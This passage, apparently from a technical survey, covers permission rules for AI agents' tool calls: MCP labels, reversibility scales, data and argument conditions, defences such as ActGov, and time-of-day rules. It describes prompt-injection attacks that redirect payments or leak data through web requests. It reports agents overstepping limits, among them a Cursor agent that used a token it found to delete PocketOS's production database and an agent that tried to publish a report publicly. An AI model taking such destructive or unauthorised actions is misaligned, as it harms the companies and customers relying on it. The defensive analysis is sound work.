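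Labels can also be wrong without malice. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied tools from 1,000 code repositories listed in MCP's official registry. They assumed honest servers and a host that asks for approval unless a tool is labeled read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairings of a destructive tool with a host, the call would still run without approval. The figure rose to at least 10.6% when they added destructive tools that their search program had missed. Some of these labels may be correct by MCP's definition, since the researchers also count sending messages and moving money as destructive.

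The read-only label looks somewhat more reliable, though the evidence is thin. Waghmare and Sufi compared suppliers' labels with their own ratings for 481 tools. Of the 292 tools labeled read-only, they rated 12 as having some effect, and 10 of those 12 as irreversible. Their ratings were drafts prepared with AI assistance, so a disagreement does not prove the supplier wrong.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a study of tools whose code does not match their descriptions, advises application builders not to trust tool metadata by default and to isolate tools whose behaviour is uncertain or risky. This is sensible for tools from unknown suppliers, but a company that runs its own tool servers can reasonably base rules on the labels its developers write.

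### How many tools carry labels

A rule based on labels is of little use if most tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a list of tools from every server with a remote address, without calling any of the tools. Of the 9,234 addresses, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and together they returned 98,291.

Across the whole registry, 26.0% of the tools had no annotation. One publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four fields on every one. Excluding that publisher's tools, 47.2% had no annotation, which is a better guide to what a company will find if it picks servers from many suppliers.

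The destructive label is much less informative than its frequency suggests. It appeared on 65.8% of tools, but most of those were also marked read-only, which makes the label meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive label that applied, whether set to true or false, and 3.1% were declared destructive. These two figures barely changed when Trofimov and Novikov excluded the dominant publisher.

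The true share of destructive tools is probably higher. Yao and colleagues examined 40 repositories in full and classed 319 of the 1,519 tools (21%) as destructive. The comparison is rough, because they used the broader definition and a different sample. They also estimated that 70% of destructive tools (95% interval 43% to 88%) had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own. A rule that requires confirmation only for tools labelled destructive would therefore miss most destructive tools. Google's rule treats a missing label as a warning, which catches these tools but also stops harmless ones whose developers left the fields blank.

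### Letting a model classify the tools

When a label is missing or doubtful, software can try to infer a tool's effect from its name, description and list of arguments. Yan built such a classifier from a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, as part of a wider study of permission rules. It sorts tools into categories by consequence, such as read, create, modify, delete, send and spend, and a tool can belong to several. A user's rules apply to the categories, so one rule on spending covers every tool that spends money.

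To test it, Yan selected 120 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each tool, and their agreement was high. Yan compared the model with simpler methods on two measures. One required an exact match with the complete set of labels, and the other ignored errors in secondary labels.

| Method | Exact match | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
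| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Read, write or admin level | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Yan had used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, exact matches fell to 69.0%, and the figure for main actions stayed at 90.0%. The read, write and admin levels did badly on exact matches because each level includes different kinds of action. They can still be good enough for a rule that only requires recognising reads, but not for one that treats spending differently from editing.

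Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence classifications to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interventions to 7%. The model had misclassified the remaining tools with high confidence, so no confidence threshold of that kind would catch them. The miss rate may be lower on a typical collection of tools, because the test set was unusually hard.

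Yan also classified ten difficult and ten clear tools ten times each. The clear tools always received the same labels, but the action labels for five of the difficult ones changed between runs. The software stores a tool's labels after classifying it, which keeps decisions consistent but can preserve a wrong label. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive the classifier, and concluded that the classifier should support fixed enforcement rather than replace it. For a company with a few dozen tools, such a model is probably best used to draft labels that a person then corrects.

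### Tools whose effect depends on the arguments

No single label can be right for every use of a general-purpose tool. One example in the MCP specification is execute_sql, which runs a database query written in SQL. That query might count last week's orders or delete them. An honest supplier has to label the tool "not read-only", and the rule then requires confirmation for every query, including the harmless ones. A shell has the same problem on a larger scale because it can run any command on a computer. Yan's classifier cannot help here because it reads only a tool's description, not the arguments of a call.

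A rule that allows every query beginning with SELECT, the SQL command for retrieving data, may also allow writes. Waghmare and Sufi warn that SELECT is not sufficient evidence of a read, because a query can call functions. For example, "SELECT purge_old_orders()" deletes rows if a developer has written the purge_old_orders function to do so.

Their software rates each tool by the worst effect it can have and lowers the rating only when the arguments match a narrow form known to be safe. Blocking only calls that contain dangerous words would be riskier, because any harmful call the developer had not thought of would run. They tried three simple queries on a test database and confirmed that the data did not change, but they do not claim that the method makes arbitrary SQL safe. A read-only database account, which was missing in the Replit case, would block the deletion however the query was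 worded.

Rules that match the text of commands can also miss the same operation when it is done through another tool. In Azure SRE Agent, a ban on "bash(az * delete *)" covers deletion commands in all the shell and cloud command tools, but not in the tool that runs Python scripts. An agent could still delete a resource from a script unless the administrator wrote a separate rule for Python.

Labels that vary with each call would address part of the problem. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether annotations should be able to change at runtime. A database server could then label one query as a read and the next as a write, although the client would still have to trust the server's labels.

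### Reads that have side effects

MCP defines a read-only tool as one with no side effects beyond the computing resources it uses. Many tools that people would call reads do not meet that standard. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of browser_find, which searches a web page but can also save its output to a file. An AI assistant helping to review their ratings overlooked this option and recommended classing the tool as having no effect.

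Fetching a web page is the more serious case because the request goes to a computer that someone else controls, and the address can carry information. If the agent follows a planted instruction to open a page whose address contains a customer's phone number, the site's owner gets the number as soon as the request arrives, even though the agent has only "read" a page and changed none of the retailer's records.

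Waghmare and Sufi identified the call that carried out the attacker's goal in 29 recorded runs of successful prompt injection attacks. The simple read/write rule would have held that call for approval in 18 of them. Catching the other 11 depended on treating web retrieval as a possible way for data to leave. Their own policy did this and would have held the call in all 29, with only nine more prompts across the attack-free runs. Because the policy took account of what the agent had already read, it did not require approval for every page.

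L3M's runtime is stricter about local files. It lets tools read freely within the agent's folders but puts tools that can read outside them in its highest risk tier, along with irreversible actions.

### Writes that are hard to undo

The "write" category covers an even wider range of risks. Saving a draft and wiring money to another bank are both writes, so a rule that treats all writes alike either requires approval for trivial changes or allows serious ones without it. Many designers therefore also consider whether a write can be undone.

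*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a reversible effect as one that the agent's software can undo by itself from a recent copy of the affected object. A change to a database is reversible if the software can still cancel the transaction. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file from a remote store that the software does not control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the finer distinctions that banks need. It sorts actions into twelve classes, in which drafting a memo is fully reversible, blocking a card is partially reversible, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. It places the last class, creating further agents or giving them credentials, outside this scale and labels it "amplifying".

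Waghmare and Sufi's scheme has five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples come from their ratings of real tools, several of which belong to Git, a program that keeps successive versions of a project.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Run | Show pending changes (git_diff_staged) |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Run, then notify | Record a new version (git_commit) |
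| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Add a database table (create_table) |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Clear the changes selected for the next version (git_reset) |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Never run without approval | Change database rows (write_query) |

R1 applies only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. MCP's labels don't include any of this information, and they have no equivalent of R2.

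Experiments showed that undoing an agent's change can erase other people's later work, even when the undo succeeds. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and then a person changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed both edits. Merging the two sets of changes preserved the person's work, but when both edits fell on the same line, the method left the conflict for someone to resolve. In another experiment, someone added a row to a table the agent had created. Deleting the table fully restored the database's original state but also deleted the new row.

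The same operation can also be reversible in one setting and not in another, so a single rating for "close tab" cannot be right in every case. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved form and then reopened it. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, which has formatting buttons, disappeared in all three.

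Reversibility also depends on how other people respond. Trofimov and Novikov describe a company that sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer does not undo anything the supplier has already done in response. They also object to placing operations on a single scale from reversible to irreversible, because other properties matter independently, such as whether an operation is safe to repeat and whether its order relative to other operations affects the result.

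People can disagree about the ratings too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 matched the draft ratings, and 67 were more severe. A company that adopts such a scale should expect to spend time deciding what counts as recovery.

The finer scale barely reduced the number of prompts in the recorded runs. With web visits counted as ordinary reads, the five-class policy would have produced 1,891 prompts, against 1,895 for the plain read/write rule. This is likely partly because few writes are easy to restore. Of the 203 tools in the registry that have some effect, Waghmare and Sufi rated only 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. Asking only about high-severity actions would have cut the prompts to 1,087 but held the harmful call in only nine of the 29 attacks.

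Changing the tools may help more than rating them more finely. For example, the retailer's request_refund tool queues a request that staff can cancel before any money moves, so the agent's call is easy to undo.

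## Conditions on data, arguments and environment

The harm a call can do depends on what it acts on as well as on whether it reads or writes. The online retailer's agent can email a customer about their own order, or email a stranger about someone else's. Both calls use the same tool and have the same label. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about fetching a web page, which is usually acceptable unless the address contains confidential data. A fixed list of permitted sites is therefore either insecure or too restrictive.

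Some reads deserve more scrutiny than some writes. If an agent adds a wrong note to an order, staff can correct it in seconds. But when it reads a customer's bank balance or a patient's diagnosis, the information enters the model's context and can end up in any later message, file or web request. Nobody can take it back once an outsider has seen it. A policy that only separates reads from writes would require approval for the note but not for reading the diagnosis.

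### Data source and sensitivity

A rule can test where data is stored, who owns it or how someone has labelled it. Glean, a company that sells workplace search and AI agents, supports all three tests. As Glean's *About agent access policies* explains, its software can check a call before the tool runs and check the result before the agent receives it. The later check is necessary for searches, because a query does not reveal which documents it will find. This condition looks for financial documents in a search result:

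```
output.structured.documents.exists(d, d.container like '/Finance/%')
```

In Glean, the condition is true if at least one document is in a folder whose path begins with /Finance/. The administrator then chooses what happens. "Filter" removes the matching documents and passes on the rest, "Block" drops the whole result, and "Flag for review" passes everything on but logs the event. Glean does not have an "ask" option.

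Other conditions test whether a document belongs to the finance group or has a "Confidential" label. An administrator can hide confidential documents from agents but leave them available in Glean's chat assistant.

All of these tests rely on stand-ins for sensitivity. An unlabeled salary spreadsheet in a personal folder would pass them all, while the folder rule would hide even the budget for the office party. A typo can also disable a rule, which is risky if the rule protects medical records. If a condition names a field that does not exist, Glean ignores the rule and lets the call proceed, much as Cedar skips a forbid policy that produces an error.

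Permission to read a document does not include permission to send it on, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) emphasise in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. They describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. The assistant needs one permission to read the records and another to process them on an outside service, because that service receives a copy. Sharing the draft with a second agent and delivering the final report each require a further decision.

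### Argument values

The simplest argument conditions are numerical limits, such as the retailer's refund thresholds. They cannot catch a mistake about identity, because a $40 refund is under the limit even if the money goes to the wrong person.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine whose rules can test ownership. In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and the agent reads a planted instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The engine refuses the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. In simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, the engine stopped 1,702 calls, of which 268 would have acted on something the customer did not own. The agents ran on small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, so larger models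 may make this mistake less often.

Arguments also differ in how much trust they need. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) separates arguments that "bind authority" from those that mainly carry content. In an email, the recipient's address determines who gets the information, while the body is content. An agent that emails summaries of web pages has to put text from untrusted pages into the body, so a rule against all untrusted text would make its job impossible. The proposed system instead sets a minimum level of trust for each argument. For example, the address might have to come from the user, while the body could come from anywhere. If nobody has specified what a tool's arguments mean, the system judges the call as a whole, which is safe but blocks more legitimate work.

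### Recipients and destinations

Glean's documentation gives two conditions on where a message goes:

```
params.channel in ['all', 'general']
params.to not like '%@yourcompany.com'
```

The first condition blocks posts to two company-wide channels in Slack, a workplace chat service, even if the user has permission to post there. Glean also suggests blocking posts to channels shared with outsiders, which in its example have names beginning with "ext-". The second condition flags email to addresses outside the company.

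Both rules are easy to write, but an agent can get around them by accident. If someone creates a public channel called "announcements", the first rule, which blocks posts to listed channels, does not cover it until an administrator adds the name. A list of approved channels would be safer, because it would block posts to new channels until they were added. The email condition checks only whether the recipient text ends with the company's domain. If the email tool accepts several addresses in one string, a message to a stranger would pass as long as a colleague's address came last.

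Uploading code raises the same problem. Programmers use the command "git push" to send their changes to a repository, which may be private or public. The command often contains only a nickname for the destination, such as "origin", so its text does not reveal which kind of repository it is. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code therefore looks up whether the destination of a push or a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) is public, private or trusted. In auto mode, a model called a classifier reviews the agent's calls in place of the user. By default, it treats only the current folder and the repositories already configured for the project as trusted. It blocks pushes to the company's other repositories until someone adds them to the settings.

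In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the second attempt, and the software asked the user what to do. Both attempts were uploads of the same report, so only a test of the destination could distinguish them.

Some evidence suggests that such facts help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, including whether repositories were public. The classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic made several changes at once, it is unclear how much the check on repositories contributed.

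A more general method attaches a list of permitted readers to each piece of data. Data may leave only if every recipient is on its list. When an agent combines two sources, the result keeps only the readers common to both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read the sales figures, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the staffing plan, the agent may send a report based on both to Ben and Carla only.

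Kim and colleagues apply this to a shell. Their software observes which files a command opens and adds those files' restrictions to whatever the command produces. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them, and it checks network requests before sending them because they cannot be recalled. They compared it with a permissive sandbox (a confined area for running commands) that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. The new shell needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on 17 office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line work. The agent's completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. The method suits a company that already keeps good records of who may read what, but it cannot make up for missing or wrong labels.

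### Facts the agent cannot supply

These conditions protect nothing if the agent can supply the facts they test, as with the confidence value in the Agentao example. If a rule allows an exchange when the field customer_confirmed is true, and the agent fills in that field, it may wrongly enter "true" because it misread the conversation or followed a planted instruction.

Sankar and colleagues avoid this by taking the facts from the retailer's records. When the agent proposes a call, their software takes a snapshot of the database and uses it to determine who owns the order and what state the order is in. The customer confirms the exchange on a separate screen that the agent does not control. The confirmation covers only that exact exchange and can be used only once.

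*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that asks the agent to declare an intent and refuses the call if that intent is not on the tool's approved list. The model writes this declaration, so the system does not accept it as proof of good behaviour. The system also checks where important arguments came from. Policy writers mark the user's instruction and certain application fields as trusted, and free text from documents or tools as untrusted. An account number that appears only in an email fails the check, but it passes if the user also gave it in the task.

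Untrusted or partly trusted material can still be useful. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps with a decision from information that grants authority. An agent can use a company directory to find the address of a recipient whom the user has already approved, but not as authority to add a new recipient.

In the customer-service simulations, Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect without their engine and none with it. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the engine and 70.9% when it explained its refusals. On a second benchmark, built around attacks, the engine reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents in that test had permission to read but not to write, so the engine also refused the writes that many legitimate tasks needed. The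 researchers proved that the engine applies its rules correctly, but the guarantee depends on accurate records and on every important call passing through the engine.

### ActGov's record of each call

Some facts are not in any database. Whether an account number came from a genuine bill or from a planted instruction may be clear only from the text the agent has read. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, address this with a system that lets a language model label such facts but not decide on the call. They assume that the user's request is genuine and that attackers can plant instructions only in material the agent reads later. ActGov, which they described in September 2026, works in four steps:

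1. Before deployment, a language model drafts rules, a program called Z3 searches them for logical gaps, and an administrator confirms them. The rules then stay fixed.
2. ActGov derives from the user's request which tools and resources the task needs.
3. When the agent proposes a call, ActGov holds it and fills in a record with a fixed set of fields.
4. Ordinary code compares the record with the rules. The call runs only if it is within the task's permissions and breaks no rule.

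The fields have three levels. Code computes the L1 fields directly, such as whether a tool sends money or data outward. Most L2 fields require reading text, which is the model's only task while the agent is working. For example, it labels an argument with one of six origins and one of ten roles from fixed lists. The origins include the user's explicit request, a trusted task document, injected content and "unknown". Code then combines these values into L3 fields.

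Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an attached electricity bill, and another email contains a planted instruction to pay a different account. If the rules accept payees from task documents, the two records would look roughly like this:

| Field | Level | Account on the bill | Account in the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task permit payments? | L1 | Yes | Yes |
| Does the call send money outward? | L1 | Yes | Yes |
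| Role of the account number | L2 | Payee | Payee |
| Origin of the account number | L2 | Trusted task document | Injected content |
| Is this origin acceptable for a payee? | L3 | Yes | No |
| Decision | | Allow | Deny |

The model has no power to approve anything, so the planted text cannot make it approve the payment. The text could still cause the model to label the attacker's account as coming from a trusted document. The code would then apply the rules correctly to false information and allow the payment.

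ActGov also has a rule for sensitive reads. An agent paying a bill may not read the bank account first unless the user's task requires checking the balance.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDyn is harder for fixed rules because its legitimate tasks often require the agent to follow instructions from third parties. The researchers developed the rules on half of the attack cases and tested them on the other half.

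| Benchmark and agent's model | Successful attacks without ActGov | With ActGov | Normal tasks completed without ActGov | With ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% | 0.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% | 0.4% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% | 0.7% | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 11.1% | 0.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% | 0% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
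| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% | 0% | 85.7% | 73.5% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% | 0% | 87.8% | 75.5% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 3.6% | 0% | 65.3% | 61.2% |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, though most had failed without it. Zhang and colleagues say it preserves the agent's usefulness, but this overstates the results on AgentDojo, where three of the four models completed at least 12 percentage points fewer normal tasks with ActGov. Progent, an earlier system that restricts tools and their arguments, did better there with DeepSeek-v4-pro, completing 81.6% of normal tasks with 0.8% of attacks succeeding. On AgentDyn, however, the same model completed only 21.7% of normal tasks with Progent.

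The rules also worked badly on unfamiliar tasks. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the normal tasks in AgentDyn with rules developed on AgentDojo, and 22.4% of those in AgentDojo with rules developed on AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either case, because the rules blocked most actions they did not cover. A company should therefore expect to revise the rules before giving its agent a new kind of work.

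### Test versus production

Software companies usually test on a separate system from production, the live system that customers depend on. Many also have a staging system, a near-copy of production for final checks. Deleting a database may be routine in testing but disastrous in production, so the environment is an obvious condition for access rules. *Chapter 4* of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit tutorial includes a policy that allows every call when the field "environment" is "development" and denies every call when it is "production". A call from staging matches neither rule, so the default denies it.

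In Microsoft's example, the field describes where the agent runs. An agent that runs in one environment can still access another, as happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Crane, describes a coding agent in Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment. To fix it, the agent set out to delete a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single volumeDelete command. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the production database, which was on that volume. The backups were lost too, because Railway kept them in the same place.

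The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but this one fits the facts. The agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but that instruction had not prevented the deletion.

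Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway kept separate disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, answering for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens did exist, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

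A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion, but it might not have suited PocketOS if the domains to be managed belonged to the production system. A production token could still have deleted the volume unless Railway also limited it to domain operations. Limiting the token by operation is therefore the better remedy, but Abdelwahab's list of ordinary tokens does not include one limited this way.

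A conditional rule could also have stopped the call, provided it tested the target:

```
if operation is volumeDelete and volume holds production data then deny
```

A rule that permitted deletions whenever the agent's own environment was "staging" would have allowed this one. The host could not easily have checked the volume's environment instead, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Railway had the records needed to look up the volume, so the check belonged in its system or in a gateway with access to those records.

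A rule can also depend on where a credential came from. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes recording this origin so that a policy engine can distinguish credentials the company issued to the agent from those the agent found in a shared workspace. Such a rule would have rejected the PocketOS token without any information about the volume. It would work only if the engine could identify which token a command used, which is hard when an agent can write its own web requests in a shell.

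Railway chose to make the operation reversible. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to the backups. The delay would not have prevented the outage, but it would have let PocketOS undo the deletion on its own.

The same confusion occurred again within months. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. This time the backups saved only part of the data.

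## Time-of-day rules

A time-based rule has a condition that depends on the time or date. The usual argument for such a rule is that several hours may pass before anyone notices a deletion made at 3 a.m. Oracle's *Restricting Access to Resources Based on Time Frame* suggests limiting access to business hours because a malicious change is more likely to go unnoticed at other times. The online retailer might likewise let its agent issue refunds only from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, when staff can spot a run of odd payments and stop it.

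Companies also set maintenance windows, which confine disruptive work to agreed times. IBM gives weekends and certain hours of the night as examples. A change freeze stops changes for a limited period. Meta freezes changes to its software around Black Friday because fewer engineers are available to fix faults and more people are using the service, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024). Temporary access can also expire automatically, for example when a contractor's contract ends or when an agent's task should be finished.

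A maintenance window at 2 a.m. on a Sunday disturbs few customers, but few people are at work to repair a mistake. Before picking the hours for each operation, the company has to decide whether it matters more to avoid disturbing customers or to have staff available.

### Roles that follow a timetable

The idea is older than AI agents. Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, in *TRBAC* (2001), added a timetable to role-based access control. Their first example is a company whose part-time staff work from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days, so the part-time role should be available only then. They write each entry in the timetable as

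(I, P, p:E)

Here, I is the overall period in which the entry applies, P is the set of repeating times within it, E enables or disables a role, and p is a priority. The part-time role needs two entries, one to enable it at 9 a.m. and one to disable it at 1 p.m. If two entries with the same priority conflict, disabling takes precedence, much as a forbid policy does in Cedar.

One role can also depend on another. In a hospital example, the night nurse's role becomes available whenever the night doctor's does, so the nurse's access depends on the doctor's duty and only indirectly on the hour. A security officer can override the timetable at any time. The definition of a user includes "an autonomous agent", though the examples are all about people. This first model limited only when roles were available. *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model*, by Joshi, Bertino and colleagues,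 later extended it.

### AgentCore's clock

AWS's AgentCore gateway gives its policy engine the current time as context.system.now. AWS uses it in a sample rule that permits refunds during business hours, shown here with shortened names:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  duration("9h") <= context.system.now.toTime() &&
  context.system.now.toTime() <= duration("17h")
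};
```

The function toTime() drops the date and returns the time since midnight. At 10:30 it returns ten and a half hours, which is between the two limits, so the permit applies. At 20:00 it does not, and the refund is denied by default unless another permit covers the call. The agent cannot change the result by writing a different time into its arguments.

The rule works only in UTC, the international reference time, which has no summer time. AWS tells authors to convert their local hours to UTC before writing a policy. In a place that changes its clocks, however, no single conversion is right all year. New York is five hours behind UTC in winter and four hours behind in summer. If the retailer's New York office converts 9:00 to 17:00 in January, it gets 14:00 to 22:00 UTC, and the window moves in March:

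| | Fixed in the rule (UTC) | New York in winter | New York in summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window opens | 14:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 |
| Window closes | 22:00 | 17:00 | 18:00 |

All summer, the agent cannot issue refunds in the first hour of the working day, but it can still issue them for an hour after the staff have gone home. Staff will soon complain about the lost morning hour, but nobody has a reason to complain about the extra evening hour, even though it defeats the purpose of the rule.

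AgentCore lets authors combine dates with hours, so the retailer could write a winter permit and a summer permit whose UTC hours are one hour earlier. Someone would have to add new dates every year. If they forgot, both permits would lapse and refunds would stop, though people would notice the problem.

Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024), the design document for the language's time functions, leaves out time zones because governments often change them and modelling them would undermine the automated reasoning that AWS uses to analyse policies. Cedar also has no clock, so the host or gateway passes in the time. For local hours, the document suggests storing each user's offset from UTC and shifting the time by it. The rule then doesn't have to handle daylight saving, but the offset in the user's record still has to change twice a year.

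The host could instead compute a value such as isWorkingHours and pass it in. Cedar's designers consider this hard to audit, because someone reading the policy cannot see which hours count as working hours.

### Schedules in a named time zone

Turnkey, a company whose software controls who may sign cryptocurrency transactions, offers time-based policies that follow local time. The feature is still in beta, as Turnkey notes. Business hours in New York look like this:

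```
CronSpan('0 9 * * 1-5', '8h', 'America/New_York')
```

The first part uses the notation of cron, a program for scheduling jobs. It means minute 0 of hour 9, on any date in any month, from Monday to Friday. The window opens then and stays open for eight hours. Because the rule names a time zone rather than a fixed offset, the window opens at 9:00 local time in both January and July. Turnkey reads the time from its own server, so a caller cannot supply a false one.

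Mistakes in the notation can also give an agent more access than the rule's author intended. Turnkey warns that writing the hours as "9-17" to mean a working day opens a new eight-hour window every hour. The last would open at 17:00, so the agent could go on signing transactions until 1 a.m. The expression "0 9 1 * 1" opens a window on every Monday and every first of the month, even if the author meant only firsts that fall on a Monday.

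The eight hours are also elapsed time. A window that opens at 10 p.m. in New York normally closes at 6 a.m., but closes at 7 a.m. on the night the clocks go forward and at 5 a.m. on the night they go back. For a maintenance window, the later close could let disruptive work run into the start of the business day.

### Where a window begins and ends

Windows that cross midnight cause trouble in AgentCore, because toTime() starts again from zero. An office in Los Angeles that works from 9:00 to 17:00 in winter needs a window from 17:00 to 01:00 UTC. If the author copies the pattern of AWS's sample, the condition requires a time that is both after 17:00 and before 01:00. No such time exists. A permit with this condition would refuse every refund, and the staff would report it on the first day. A forbid with the same condition would never block anything, and the mistake might go unnoticed for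 months. The correct test joins the two halves with "or":

```
context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("17h") ||
context.system.now.toTime() < duration("1h")
```

End points are easy to get slightly wrong. AWS's rule includes both ends, so it allows a refund at exactly 17:00, which is harmless. Google Cloud's *Configuring time and day access conditions* contains a larger error of the same kind. One example is meant to admit shift workers from 9 to 5, but it tests whether the hour is at most 17. That is still true at 17:59, so the workers keep access for almost an extra hour. Another version on the same page stops correctly at 17:00 but starts at 9:30.

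Google's documentation also contains a time-zone error. It gives two expressions for temporary access from 10 p.m. to midnight on 1 March 2020. The first uses Los Angeles time. The second uses an offset of +08:00, although Los Angeles is at −08:00 in winter, and starts an hour late, at 11 p.m. As written, it would grant access from 7 to 8 a.m. Los Angeles time.

Rules that depend on weekdays or holidays need more information than the time of day. AWS's business-hours rule, for example, also applies on Sundays. Cedar has no function that returns the day of the week, so the host has to pass it in. The host should use the local calendar, because at 4 p.m. on a winter Friday in Los Angeles, it is already Saturday in UTC.

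Google provides a weekday function, but the policy writer has to add holidays by hand. Its example excludes 4 July. In 2026 that date fell on a Saturday, and many American offices closed on Friday 3 July instead, when the rule would have allowed access as usual. A company's existing staff calendar is a better source for holidays than a list of dates in a policy.

A policy engine normally checks each call separately, so a window can close in the middle of a task. Suppose the retailer's agent pays a refund at 16:59 and tries to mark the order as refunded at 17:01. If both tools close at 17:00, the engine refuses the second call. The next morning the refund still looks unpaid, and another agent may pay it again. Checking the time only at the start of a task would avoid this, but a long task could then run all night. It is safer to stop new tasks some time before the window closes, or to combine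 the two steps in one tool. Meta takes the first approach by requiring ongoing software releases to finish before a freeze begins.

Waiting for approval creates a similar gap between the time check and the call. If the agent asks for a refund at 16:55 and a manager approves it at 17:20, the host should check the time again before it runs the call.

### When a temporary rule runs out

A permit with an end date fails safely, because default deny takes over once it expires. AWS's sample permit for refunds in January 2025 ends one second early, at 23:59:59 on the 31st, but this only blocks refunds in the last second of the month. Expiry would also limit the damage from forgotten credentials. If the token in the PocketOS case had expired after its original job, the agent could not have used it.

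A forbid with an end date works the other way. Suppose the retailer freezes prices over Christmas:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"change_price", resource)
when {
  context.system.now >= datetime("2026-12-18T05:00:00Z") &&
  context.system.now <  datetime("2027-01-04T05:00:00Z")
};
```

In New York, the freeze runs from midnight on 18 December to midnight on 4 January. If an older permit covers price changes, the agent can make them again when the freeze ends. The retailer wants this after a Christmas freeze, but it would be a mistake if the freeze were imposed because of a fault in the pricing software, since the freeze would end even if nobody had fixed the fault. Turnkey's documentation gives the same warning about its timed denials, which the engine skips outside their window. A freeze that depends on an event should therefore have no end date, and a person should lift it.

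A freeze can also stop applying when the current time is missing, because Cedar skips a forbid policy that produces an error. This risk is greatest where a developer has to write the code that supplies the time.

### The Replit freeze

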